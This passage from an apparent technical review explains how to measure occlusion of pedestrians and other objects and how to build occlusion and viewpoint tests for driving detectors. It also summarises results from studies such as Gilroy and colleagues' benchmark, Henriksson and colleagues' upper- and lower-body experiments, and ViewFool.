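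The method's estimate of occlusion changes in large steps. A low wall that hides only the feet and ankles makes both lower legs count as hidden, which is 18% of the body surface. A post in front of one shoulder makes the upper torso and an upper arm count as hidden, which is 22.5%. But a bag held in front of the stomach covers no keypoint, so it doesn't change the estimate.

This measure also counts self-occlusion, where the pedestrian's own body hides a part, which the box and pixel measures leave out. Gilroy and colleagues consider this an advantage because a detector may depend on the hidden part, but it makes the figures harder to compare. A pedestrian seen from the side may have the far shoulder, arm and hip out of sight. On a literal reading of the table, that pedestrian is at least 54% occluded even with nothing in front of them, because the far upper leg also counts as hidden when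 the hip is. Side views are common on the road. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyses a version of EuroCity Persons with labelled keypoints, in which 31.3% of the pedestrians face sideways.

The software uses the body proportions of an average adult. The rule of nines performs poorly for children and people of unusual build, according to *AI-Driven Three-Dimensional Reconstruction and Quantitative Analysis for Burn Injury Assessment* (2026), so the occlusion levels of child pedestrians are probably less accurate. The software can also miss a pedestrian if the image is blurred or the clothing matches the background, so a test set labelled only by this software would lack some of the pedestrians hardest to detect. For their own detection tests, Gilroy and colleagues manually checked complex cases at very high occlusion levels.

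### One pedestrian, six occlusion levels

Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and 34 wide, and a car hides the lower 50 pixels of that height. The visible half spans the full width. Without the car, the pedestrian would cover 2,000 pixels, of which 1,160 are visible.

| Measure | Calculation | Occlusion level | Range in EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight boxes | 1 − (34 × 50)/(34 × 100) | 50% | Moderate |
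| CityPersons boxes | 1 − (34 × 50)/(41 × 100) | 59% | Moderate |
| Pixels | 1 − 1,160/2,000 | 42% | Moderate |
| Body surface, hips just visible | 4 × 9% | 36% | Low |
| Body surface, hips hidden | 36% + 18% | 54% | Moderate |
| Body surface, hips and wrists hidden | 54% + 9% | 63% | Moderate |

This pedestrian is 50% occluded when measured by box height, which puts it in the "occluded" test group of EuroCity Persons. A measurement of 36% would put the same pedestrian in the "reasonable" group, which covers occlusion below 40%. All six results count as heavy occlusion in CityPersons, although 36% is only one percentage point above the limit.

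The body-surface measure gives 36% only if the edge of the car is just below the hips. If the edge is slightly higher, the lower torso also counts as hidden, and hanging arms can add another 9 percentage points. Raising the edge by a few centimetres can therefore increase the result from 36% to 63%, while the box and pixel measures barely change.

### Rendering the scene twice

A driving simulator can supply the pixels that a photograph lacks. The software first renders the scene as the camera would record it and counts the target's visible pixels. It then removes the occluders, renders the scene again from the same position and repeats the count:

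occlusion level = 1 − (pixels with the occluders ÷ pixels without them)

This measurement does not require guessing where the feet are, and it still works when the target is visible on both sides of a lamp post. Truncation and self-occlusion affect both renders equally, so the ratio measures only occlusion by objects between the camera and the target.

Onyenweaku and colleagues did this in CARLA, a driving simulator, for 573 frames with 3,293 pedestrians. They classed a pedestrian as occluded if less than 80% of the pedestrian's pixels remained visible, which gave 1,493 occluded and 1,800 visible pedestrians. The simulated camera was only 15 centimetres above the ground, as on a small robot, so these proportions do not represent the view from a car.

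The measured degree of occlusion depends on what the software removes. The paper describes removing the occluding "actors", which in CARLA are the vehicles, people and other objects added to a map. If a building that belongs to the map stays in place, it hides the same pixels in both renders and does not affect the ratio. Crowds need more than two renders, because the person in front is also a target, so the software would have to render each person alone.

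The researchers needed these measurements to check a method that recognizes occlusion without labels by comparing two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. The first comes from the height of the detector's box, which changes little if the box still covers the whole person. The second comes from a depth network and uses the nearest surface in the box, which often belongs to the occluder. In one KITTI frame, the first estimate was 20.8 metres and the second was 13.6 metres, which suggests that something stood in front of the pedestrian.

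The method multiplies the nearest depth by the box height and treats low values as signs of occlusion. Given a heavily occluded KITTI pedestrian and a fully visible one, this score ranked them correctly about 91% of the time. On CARLA, with the 80% cut-off, it was correct 82% of the time. The score only ranks pedestrians and does not estimate what percentage of each is hidden, so it cannot be used to set the levels in an occlusion sweep.

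### Which part is hidden, and how many pixels remain

A single percentage does not show which part of the target is hidden. A pedestrian with hidden legs and one with a hidden head and chest can both be 50% occluded by box height. Braun and colleagues note that parked cars and other obstacles usually hide the lower part of a pedestrian. Hidden heads are rare in their training images, and they found that pedestrians with hidden heads were particularly difficult to detect. Gilroy and colleagues, by contrast, found that detection declined with occlusion whether or not the head was visible. A sweep that always covers the target from the bottom up cannot resolve this disagreement, because it never hides the head while leaving the legs visible. The keypoint labels in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* record whether each joint is hidden, so researchers can compare pedestrians by hidden part as well as by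 percentage.

The percentage also leaves out the target's size in the image. A pedestrian 200 pixels tall and 68 wide who is hidden from the waist down is 50% occluded and has a visible box of 6,800 square pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall and 17 wide at the same occlusion level has a visible box of 425 square pixels, a sixteenth as large.

Benchmarks limit this effect by setting a minimum pedestrian height. The "reasonable" group requires more than 40 pixels in EuroCity Persons and at least 50 in CityPersons. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall has these heights at distances of about 42 and 34 metres. Both limits apply to the pedestrian's full height, including the hidden part, so neither guarantees a minimum number of visible pixels.

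## How is an occlusion sweep built, and what have sweeps found?

In most occlusion sweeps, detection declines slowly at first, then much faster once more than about half of the target is hidden. The exact curve depends on the occluder and which part of the target it covers.

### Building a sweep

The tester first runs the detector on the original images and keeps only the targets it finds, because occlusion cannot be the reason a detector misses a pedestrian it already misses in full view. Different detectors find slightly different sets of targets, so a tester comparing several can either keep only the targets that all of them find, or keep every target and report recall at 0% occlusion alongside the other levels. The first choice removes many small and dark targets, so recall at every level will probably be higher than on ordinary street images.

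Next, the tester chooses an occluder and a direction. A parked car usually hides a pedestrian from the feet up, while a van can hide one from the side. Software moves the edge of the occluder across the target until it hides 20% of the target, saves the image, and continues to 40%, 60% and 80%. At each level, the occluder should still cover everything it covered before. If the software picks a new random position at each level, the detector may miss a pedestrian at 20%, when the patch covers the head, and find the same pedestrian at 40%, when it covers the legs.

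Large steps in coverage can hide the point where performance collapses. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* tested an orientation-estimation model by covering a growing share of the box around each object with a black rectangle, in steps of 10%. The model estimated the orientation to within 30° for 79.8% of objects with no rectangle and for 74.8% at 40% coverage. Accuracy was still 70.8% at 50%, but it fell to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. A sweep that jumped from 40% to 80% would not have shown that most of this drop came after 50%.

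The true box covers the target's full extent and stays the same throughout the sweep. Detectors can learn to predict such boxes. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x on KITTI, whose boxes include the hidden part of each pedestrian. At every occlusion level, the median height of the predicted boxes was 99–100% of the annotated height. However, 15% of the predicted boxes around largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% around fully visible ones. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of an object, so detectors trained on COCO are at a disadvantage in a sweep.

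Finally, the tester reruns the detector at every level and checks whether one of its boxes matches the target. Here is a possible result for one pedestrian, with a required IoU of 0.5:

| Occlusion level | Score of the best box | IoU with the full-extent box | Found at a threshold of 0.5 | Found at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
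| 40% | 0.62 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.31 | No | No |

At 60% occlusion, the detector misses the pedestrian because the score is too low, and a lower threshold would recover the detection. At 80%, the box has the wrong extent, so lowering the threshold does not help. A tester who records only "found" or "missed" cannot distinguish these two failures. Plotting the share of many targets found at each occlusion level gives a curve of recall against occlusion.

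Matching is hardest when the occluder belongs to the same class as the target. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of the same size, and one covers 80% of the other from the side. The boxes are offset by a fifth of their width, so their IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If the detector finds only the person in front, that person's box still counts as a match for the person behind. The tester can prevent this by also labelling the occluder and matching its box first.

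### Pasted, rendered and natural occluders

A tester can paste an occluder onto a photograph, place one in a simulated scene, or collect photographs in which something hides the target. Pasting gives the most control, because the target's pose, size and lighting stay the same and the tester knows exactly which pixels the occluder covers. But the detector may react to the pasted occluder's sharp edges or wrong lighting rather than to the hidden pixels.

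*What Do They See?* (2026) studies driving models by removing one object at a time from street images and having an image generator fill the gap with realistic background. It avoids colour fills, blurring and pasted patches so that changes in the output are more likely to come from the object's absence than from an unnatural-looking edit. A tester could use the same kind of software to blend an occluder into a scene, but would have to recheck the occlusion level because the generator might alter pixels outside the intended area.

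The occluder's colour also affects recognition. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) tested people and neural networks on objects behind occluders coloured to blend in with the object or the scene, with black occluders as a control. The blended colours made recognition harder for people, and scene colours made it harder than object colours did. Most of the transformers, which are networks that relate all parts of an image to each other, showed a similar trend. A sweep that uses only black patches may therefore underestimate the effect of a grey car that partly hides an object in front of a grey building.

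The shape of the occluder can matter as much as the fraction of the object it hides. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) reports that classifiers, especially convolutional ones, lost much more accuracy than people did when objects were visible only through gaps in a fence or leaves. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compared convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They were about equally accurate on unoccluded vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when many small occluders were scattered over the vehicle. A road test that uses only solid patches would not reveal such a difference for objects like a cyclist behind railings.

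The hardest type of occluder varies between models. The classifiers in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* did worse when cut-out objects hid the target than when white boxes did. The orientation model above did worse with rectangles, with an accuracy of 44.0% when a black rectangle covered 70% of the target's box and 63.0% when cut-out objects hid 60–80% of the target. The two occlusion levels are defined differently, and irregular cut-outs may leave several separate parts of the target visible where a rectangle leaves one strip.

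In a simulator, the tester can move a van sideways in front of a pedestrian, and the software renders the correct shadows and perspective at each position. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) hides a stop sign to different degrees behind ambulances and a pedestrian in CARLA. The tester knows the exact occlusion level, but a detector trained on photographs may do worse on rendered images for reasons unrelated to occlusion, so the tester should also report recall for the unoccluded simulated targets.

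Natural occluders look realistic, but the pedestrians usually differ from one occlusion level to the next. In the KITTI test set used by Onyenweaku and colleagues, occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and fully visible ones 13.2 metres, so part of the difference in their miss rates may come from distance. A tester can compare pedestrians within narrow distance bands, but this leaves few examples in each. In the study, the band from 5 to 10 metres contained only 10 heavily occluded pedestrians whom the detector had found. Video partly solves the problem because it can show the same pedestrian walking behind a parked car and coming out again, but pose and distance also change as the pedestrian moves.

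Artificial and natural occlusion do not always lead to the same conclusion. When Onyenweaku and colleagues added artificial occluders to YOLOv8x's training images, its mAP rose by 0.041 on the more heavily occluded pedestrians in KITTI but did not improve on CityPersons. A detector that has learned to handle artificial patches may therefore still struggle with the occluders on particular streets.

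### Seven detectors on 820 pedestrians

The most detailed of the earlier pedestrian tests is the 2022 benchmark by Gilroy and colleagues. It contains 820 pedestrians in 724 images, with occlusion levels from 0 to 99% and at least 55 pedestrians in each band of 10 percentage points. Some pedestrians are behind natural occluders and others behind pasted ones. The researchers set the levels with their body-surface method. Different pedestrians appear in different bands, so the benchmark only approximates a strict sweep.

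The study tested seven detectors, all trained on COCO. The detectors are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Correct detections generally began to fall markedly once more than 50% of the pedestrian was hidden. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, began to miss many pedestrians at 30% occlusion and had the lowest overall mAP, 0.361. CenterNet had the highest, 0.533, and did best at every occlusion level up to 80%. Above 80%, the two-stage Mask R-CNN did best.

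Two other one-stage detectors, SSD and SSDLite, found the most pedestrians at high occlusion levels, but they also produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. In one image, Faster R-CNN output four boxes and scored the correct one at 0.88. SSD output 84 boxes for the same image and scored the correct one at about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed it. SSD's high recall under heavy occlusion therefore depended on keeping boxes that a car's software would probably discard.

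The number of false positives per image barely changed with the occlusion level. Most false positives surrounded something other than the target, so hiding more of the target did not affect them.

Gilroy and colleagues also ran the detectors on KITTI, using 1,669 fully visible pedestrians, 236 partly occluded ones and 208 in the most heavily occluded group. As in the main test, every detector did worse in each more heavily occluded group, but the ranking changed, with Mask R-CNN first instead of CenterNet. The KITTI pedestrians differ from those in the main test in size and lighting as well as in what occludes them, so it is unclear which of these differences changed the ranking.

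To examine the role of the head, Gilroy and colleagues divided their 820 pedestrians into 568 with a visible head and 252 with a hidden one. The paper's text gives the first number as 582, but only 568 fits the total. The performance of Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet declined with rising occlusion in both groups, and the researchers conclude from this that these detectors are not biased towards the head. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because performance could decline in both groups and still be lower in one than in the other. A direct test would compare pedestrians at the same occlusion level, some with the head hidden and others with the legs hidden.

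### Hiding the upper or the lower body

*Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (Henriksson, Berger and Ursing, 2022) came closer to such a test. It pasted one of two occluders onto every pedestrian in a set of KITTI images. A cardboard box covered the upper body, as if the person were carrying it, and a brick wall covered everything below the waist. Each position had one occlusion level, so the experiment compares two positions but doesn't show how detection changes as occlusion increases.

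They trained three copies of a small YOLO model. One learned from the normal pedestrian boxes, the second from only the upper half of each box and the third from only the lower half. The table gives average precision for pedestrians:

| Training labels | No occluder | Cardboard box over upper body | Wall over lower body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Upper half | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
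| Lower half | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.638 |

The full-body model's average confidence fell more when the upper body was hidden, by 0.13 with the cardboard box compared with 0.04 with the wall. The model stopped detecting the pedestrian, or its confidence fell by more than 0.5, in 8.3% of frames with the cardboard box and 1.0% with the wall. Henriksson and colleagues take this to mean that the upper body is considerably more important for detection, which agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that pedestrians with hidden heads are particularly difficult to detect.

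The two occluders also differ in shape and texture, so position may not explain the whole difference. Swapping them, with the wall over the upper body and the cardboard box over the legs, would help separate the two explanations. Even a modest departure from the training data lowered the full-body model's average precision about as much as hiding the lower body behind the wall. The model had trained only on colour images, and its average precision fell to 0.814 when the unoccluded images were converted to greyscale.

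An occluder next to the part a model had to find also lowered its average precision. A cardboard box over the upper body reduced the lower-half model's average precision from 0.845 to 0.787, even though that model only had to find legs. The wall reduced the upper-half model's average precision from 0.852 to 0.823. The mixing of features from neighbouring parts of the image could explain these losses, but so could an occluder that reached slightly past the waist.

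With the cardboard box in place, the lower-half model was more confident than the full-body model in 60% of the test frames. Henriksson and colleagues therefore propose running the half-body models when the main model has low confidence. They tested only 314 images with pedestrians, and they do not report how many extra false detections adding the half-body models would produce.

For other objects, the vulnerable part may be different. Wu, Moemeni and colleagues, in *Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Occluded Object Detection*, introduce NOODLES1, a set of 5,970 images from the University of Nottingham. It contains bottles, cups, bowls and plates photographed in one room under artificial light. The images vary in three respects:

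- The hidden share is zero, below 20%, from 20% to 60%, or above 60%.
- The hidden part is at the left, right, top, bottom or centre.
- The occluder belongs to the same class as the target, to another of the four classes or to none of them, like a towel or a hand.

The researchers photographed each combination about equally often, a balance that natural street images would not provide. They trained seven convolutional detectors on four fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. For most of the detectors, recall fell slightly under light occlusion, stayed about the same or rose a little under medium occlusion, and then dropped considerably above 60% occlusion. The curve therefore has much the same shape for kitchenware as for pedestrians. Whether the occluder belonged to the same class as the target made no consistent difference.

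For three detectors that adjust a fixed set of starting boxes, hiding an object's top did less harm than hiding its bottom, left or right side, and hiding its centre did the least. The result for the centre is doubtful because Wu and colleagues used pasted-in occluders only for that position, where it was difficult to photograph a small object exactly in front of a larger one. The smaller effect could come from the position, the artificial occluders or both.

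The detectors' mAP ranged from 0.86 for FCOS to 0.29 for CSP, with R-FCN at 0.44. FCOS uses positions throughout an object's box and predicts the distance from each one to the four sides. R-FCN divides a proposed region into sections, scores each section for a particular part of the object, such as the left edge of a bowl, and combines the scores. If something covers the left edge, that section gets a low score because its features are wrong. CSP learns to recognize the centre of an object's box, and Wu and colleagues argue that training fails if an occluder covers the centre in many of the images.

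This explanation for CSP is hard to reconcile with the pedestrian results above, in which CenterNet did best even though it also predicts an object's centre. CenterNet was trained on the much larger and more varied COCO collection, while CSP had fewer than 5,000 training images. CSP's low score may be due more to its training in this experiment than to detecting objects by their centres.

Wu and colleagues also changed the mix of training images while keeping the total at 1,200. SSD did better when they replaced the unoccluded images with occluded ones, and its performance fell most when they removed the lightly occluded ones. They suggest that light occlusion is especially useful because it shows the network most of the object together with an occluder. The training and test images show the same 20 objects in the same room, so this advice would need testing on street scenes before anyone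 applied it to a driving detector.

### Separating the occluder from the missing pixels

A benchmark published in 2026 as a dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is meant to separate the effect of the missing pixels from that of the added occluder. It covers people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses, lorries and stop signs, and uses data from COCO and the driving dataset BDD100K. Its results are best treated as provisional, because a dataset card is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed paper and this one omits the detection threshold and the required IoU.

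The main sweep measured recall at five occlusion levels, with 2,000 targets for YOLOv8m and 1,000 each for FCOS and Deformable DETR, a variant of the detection transformer:

| Occlusion level | YOLOv8m | FCOS | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| 20% | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| 40% | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| 60% | 65% | 64% | 68% |
| 80% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

YOLOv8m lost about 4 points in each of the first two steps, 8 in the third and 21 in the last, so more than half of its total loss occurred between 60% and 80% occlusion. Deformable DETR started highest, but at 80% all three detectors had kept between 54% and 56% of their original recall. Transformers had an advantage with scattered occluders in the CLIP study, but not here at 80% occlusion. The two tests differ in task and type of occluder, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

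The counts behind these percentages also suggest how the detectors fail. Compared with 0% occlusion, Deformable DETR made 175 fewer correct detections and 137 more false positives at 60%. At 80%, it made 389 fewer correct detections but only 85 more false positives. The other two detectors show a similar pattern. At medium levels, the detectors may still draw boxes for many targets but make them too small or put them in the wrong place, while at 80% they tend to draw no box. These are net changes, so some of the extra boxes could also surround the occluder.

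Two further experiments used YOLOv8m and started with 500 targets. The first added a distractor to the image but left the target visible, to control for the presence of a new object. The second truncated the target, which removed pixels without adding an occluder.

| Level | Recall with distractor | Targets with distractor | Recall with truncation | Targets with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
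| 0% | 78% | 500 | 78% | 500 |
| 20% | 77% | 490 | 75% | 500 |
| 40% | 76% | 479 | 69% | 500 |
| 60% | 76% | 472 | 52% | 500 |
| 80% | 76% | 460 | 26% | 500 |

The distractor lowered recall by only 2 points, compared with 37 for the occluder in the main sweep, so the presence of a pasted object explains very little of the loss. This control had 460 targets instead of 500, perhaps because larger distractors did not fit next to some of them. Even if the detector had missed the other 40, recall would have been 350/500, or 70%, so the distractor could account for at most 8 points.

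Truncation lowered recall by 52 points, more than occlusion did. If the occluder's own features were the main problem, removing the target's pixels without adding an occluder should have lowered recall less. But the number of false positives also fell, from 904 to 422, which suggests that truncation removed other objects and parts of the background, in which case the target lost surrounding context as well as pixels. The result also depends on whether the true box includes the removed part.

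The controls therefore show that an occluder must cover the target to seriously harm detection, but not how much of the harm comes from missing pixels and how much from mixed features. A test could separate the two by covering the same pixels of each target once with a plain patch and once with a realistic object, as the classifier experiments did with white boxes and cut-out objects.

### Open-vocabulary detectors

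*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested three detectors for robots that pick up objects: Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3. All three are open-vocabulary, meaning they take their classes from text. In simulated tabletop scenes, 3, 6, 9 or 12 food items stood between the camera and a named target such as a soup can. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels independently of the detectors, and the paper classed the target as visible if there were at least 40.

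The target was visible in every scene with three items in front of it, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. Grounding DINO's average confidence was 0.40 in both cases, and it still reported the target in 92% of the most crowded scenes because it had detected other, similar items. The share of its confident boxes that matched the target fell from 29% to zero. OWLv2's confidence fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the target disappeared, but its share of matching boxes also fell, from 100% to zero.

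This confirms that the matching step matters in a driving test. If a tester only checks whether the detector reports a pedestrian somewhere in the image, a missed target can look like a success because the detector found a second pedestrian on the pavement.

In another arrangement, He placed the items in a ring that left the target visible at nearly every density. As the ring grew, Grounding DINO went from reporting the target in every scene to reporting it in about 40% of them. In the benchmark above, a distractor beside the target had almost no effect. However, a ring of twelve similar items creates much more clutter than one pasted object, and He's measure counts confident reports without checking which item they refer to. These results suggest that a control should match the occlusion condition in roughly the number and kind of objects.

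On real video from DAVIS, a collection of clips with outlined objects, Grounding DINO reported the object in 99% of 138 frames in which its visible area was less than 30% of the clip's median. In 94% of those detections, the box did not match the tracked object. Confusion with another object of the same class cannot explain all of these failures, because most of the frames came from clips with only one such object. The comparison used only the object's visible part, so a correct box around its full extent could also count as a failure.

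*Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) reports results on natural occlusion from OVIS, a video dataset that groups objects by how much of them is hidden. The paper took an existing system that outlines objects and replaced its image network with DeCLIP, the paper's own. On the most heavily occluded group, this raised average precision by 2.3 points for the smaller version and 5.9 for the larger one. Better image features can therefore help with heavy occlusion, but the gain may not carry over fully from outlining objects in video to detecting them from a car.

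### Driving models and natural street scenes

Driving research also uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Most recent tests of these models do not measure how much of a target can be hidden before the model misses it. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) covers part of a street scene with a large black block. In one example, the block hid the centre of the view, and the model still listed cyclists and pedestrians but answered "uncertain" when asked for a driving decision. This test is closer to sensor blockage than to an occlusion sweep.

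*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces O-Bench, which tests multimodal models with questions about occlusion in 1,365 images assembled from layers. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) concerns hidden road users who are relevant to a car's planned route. Both test reasoning about occlusion, but a model could do well on such questions and still miss a particular half-hidden pedestrian.

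Occlusion also causes failures in complete driving simulations. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) uses CLIP to warn a simulated car of danger and reports that CLIP can underestimate the danger when a cone or another vehicle partly hides a barrier. This caused about 5% of the remaining collisions on one track and was the main type of failure on a harder map. These cases don't show how much occlusion it takes to cause a failure, because nobody set the occlusion level.

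For ordinary detectors, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of the YOLO family, recommends that future benchmarks report results separately by occlusion level, object size and crowding. *Comparative Benchmarking of Single-View and Multi-View Models for Partially Obscured Object Detection*, a student project at Duke University, already compares detectors by the visibility of real objects. It reports that a YOLO model reached an accuracy of 7.7% for objects less than 40% visible, while BEVFormer, which combines the views of several cameras, stayed above 30%. BEVFormer receives more information about each scene, so the gap reflects the extra cameras as well as the detectors.

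## How is a viewpoint test built, and what have such tests found?

In a viewpoint test, the tester turns the target or moves the camera. Image classifiers have misclassified most unusual views of familiar objects, although many of those views would be rare on a road. 3D detectors, which also estimate an object's distance and size, have lost a large part of their score when the tester raised the camera by less than a metre, mainly because their distance estimates were wrong.

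### Turning the target

The tester needs images of the same object from many angles, so the test usually starts with a 3D computer model or a real object on a turntable. For a car, a grid of 36 azimuths, 10° apart, and four elevations gives 144 images. The tester runs the detector on each image and matches the detector's boxes to the true box, as in an occlusion sweep. Unlike in that sweep, the true box changes with the angle, so the software recalculates it from the object's outline for each image.

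Turning the target also changes its size in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 metres away is about 150 pixels wide when broadside and 60 when head-on. If the detector misses only the head-on car, the cause could be the angle or the smaller size. As a control, the tester can move the head-on car to about 19 metres, where its bounding box covers the same area as that of the broadside car at 30 metres.

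A full grid of poses quickly becomes too large. Steps of 10° in yaw, pitch and roll (the rotations about an object's three axes) give 46,656 combinations, even without changing the object's position. Researchers who want to cover all poses therefore either sample them randomly or search for poses where the model does badly. A search starts from one or more poses, measures how the output changes when the pose changes slightly, and moves towards poses with worse results. Random sampling can be used to estimate how often a model fails within the chosen range, but a search finds failures without showing how common they are.

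### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues used both methods on 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. To check that the renders were realistic enough, they first rendered the objects from ordinary angles. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of these images correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

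They then rotated each object randomly about all three axes and placed it at random positions in the camera's view, against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the images correctly, which the paper reports as a 97% failure rate. Lighting made little difference, with accuracy for the median object differing by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes.

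The 97% is a share of all the poses the researchers allowed, most of which are rare in traffic. Random rotation leaves most buses tipped onto their side, roof or nose, and random placement makes many of them very small in the image. The correct classifications clustered at certain angles and short distances.

Rotations as small as 10.31° in yaw, 8.02° in pitch or 9.17° in roll could also cause errors. A car turns through 10° of yaw at the start of almost any bend, but these are the smallest rotations found to cause errors, and most objects may tolerate more.

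Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, failed on 75.5%. The researchers chose these poses because they fooled Inception-v3, so 75.5% is not YOLOv3's failure rate over all poses. The results show that the weakness was not limited to one network or one set of training images.

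Adding failing poses of the 30 objects to the training images did not help much with other objects of the same classes, so a network that has learned to recognize one upside-down school bus may still fail on another.

### Searching for failing viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues needed a computer model of every object they tested. In *ViewFool* (2022), Dong, Ruan and colleagues extended the search to real objects. They took 100 photographs of an object and trained a neural radiance field (NeRF) on them. A NeRF is a network that represents the colour and density of each point in space, and it can render the object from positions that weren't photographed.

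ViewFool changes six quantities: three camera angles and three coordinates of the camera's position. It looks for a whole group of failing viewpoints instead of a single one, by maximizing

average classification loss + λ × entropy

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and the entropy measures how widely the viewpoints are spread. Without the entropy term, the search would settle on a narrow range of viewpoints. A photographer might not be able to match one of these exactly, and the failure might depend on a flaw in the rendering. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6° to 21.6°.

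On 100 computer models of objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of images from random viewpoints within the allowed range and 89% of images from the viewpoints that ViewFool generated. The gap illustrates the difference between average and worst-case scores. At the single viewpoint at the centre of each group, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the NeRF renders and 91% of the images of the original object. Most of the failures were therefore not due to rendering flaws.

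They repeated the check with eight real objects, filming each one around its failing viewpoint and testing 100 frames. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects, including a school bus, but none for the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every side, and Alcorn and colleagues had also found that ball-like objects were much easier to recognize across poses.

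Dong and colleagues used ViewFool to build ImageNet-V, a test set with 100 images of each of the 100 computer models on a white background. Of 40 classifiers, most were right on 70–80% of images from natural viewpoints, but the best, a large transformer, reached only 49.85% on ImageNet-V. Training methods that help against noise and other image damage did not produce good results on ImageNet-V, so a score on image corruptions is a poor substitute for a viewpoint test.

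Photo collections such as ObjectNet and OOD-CV also contain unusual viewpoints. But *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that they cannot measure performance at the worst viewpoint, because they contain only the views that someone happened to photograph. The paper also criticizes ViewFool for finding too little variety in failing viewpoints. ViewFool models an object's failing viewpoints with a single bell-shaped distribution, so it may find that a classifier fails on a bus seen from above but miss that it also fails on a bus seen from behind.

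A successor, GMVFool, fits several such distributions at once. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used it to build a larger test set, ImageNet-V+, and to train classifiers on the viewpoints it found to cause errors. They report that this training made various classifiers significantly more robust, a better result than Alcorn and colleagues got with their 30 objects. They also introduced ViewRS, which calculates a range of viewpoint changes that are certain not to alter a classifier's prediction.

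All these searches targeted classifiers, which don't have to locate the object, so scores on ImageNet-V can't substitute for a detector's recall on the road.

### Moving the camera

To test a different camera mounting, the tester keeps the scene fixed and changes the camera's height, pitch or position, preferably one at a time. Each change shifts objects in the image differently. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, pitching the camera by 10° shifts the horizon by about 176 pixels, and objects near it move by almost the same amount. Raising the camera by 1 metre leaves the horizon in place but moves an object 10 metres away by 100 pixels and one 100 metres away by 10 pixels.

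A target's shift in the image depends on its distance, so the software has to project each target's 3D position into the new image and draw a new box, rather than move all the old boxes by the same amount. It also has to recalculate the occlusion levels, because a higher camera may capture a pedestrian who was hidden behind the bonnet of a parked car. The tester's own car can also block the view. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) left out their lowest planned camera position because the bonnet blocked part of the image.

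The tester also has to decide whether to update the calibration, which describes the camera's internal properties, such as focal length, and its position and orientation on the car. Many 3D detectors and driving models use these values as inputs. Updating them simulates a correctly calibrated camera in a new place, while keeping the old values simulates a camera that someone has knocked or remounted without recalibrating. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

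A useful control is a second copy of the detector trained on data from the new position. If it also does badly there, the new view is probably harder in itself. If it does well, the original detector's drop in performance comes from the mismatch between its training and test viewpoints.

### Simulated, photographed and synthesised views

A simulator can render the same moment from any camera position, with correct bounding boxes and depths. Its textures, lighting and vehicles may look artificial, so the tester should first compare the detector's results on simulated and real images at the original viewpoint, as Alcorn and colleagues did with their ordinary views.

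Photographs from several positions avoid rendering artefacts, but the scene can change between shots, as when pedestrians move on a busy street, unless several cameras take them at the same instant. For *Evaluation of Object Detection Proposals Under Condition Variations*, Rezazadegan, Shirazi and colleagues (2015) moved a camera sideways in steps of 22 centimetres by day and by night. Each step changes the viewing angle to an object 10 metres away by only about 1.3°. They tested methods for proposing regions, the first step of a two-stage detector, and found that one of them, EdgeBoxes, was not robust to the movement.

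The third option is to synthesise new views from recorded drives. Software builds a 3D model of the recorded scene and renders it from a camera position that the recording car never had. The streets and traffic are real, but the software has to fill in surfaces that no camera captured. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *VR-Drive* that synthesised images may contain artefacts, especially in occluded or textureless regions. If a pedestrian was half hidden in the recording, the software estimates the pixels that a higher camera would reveal.

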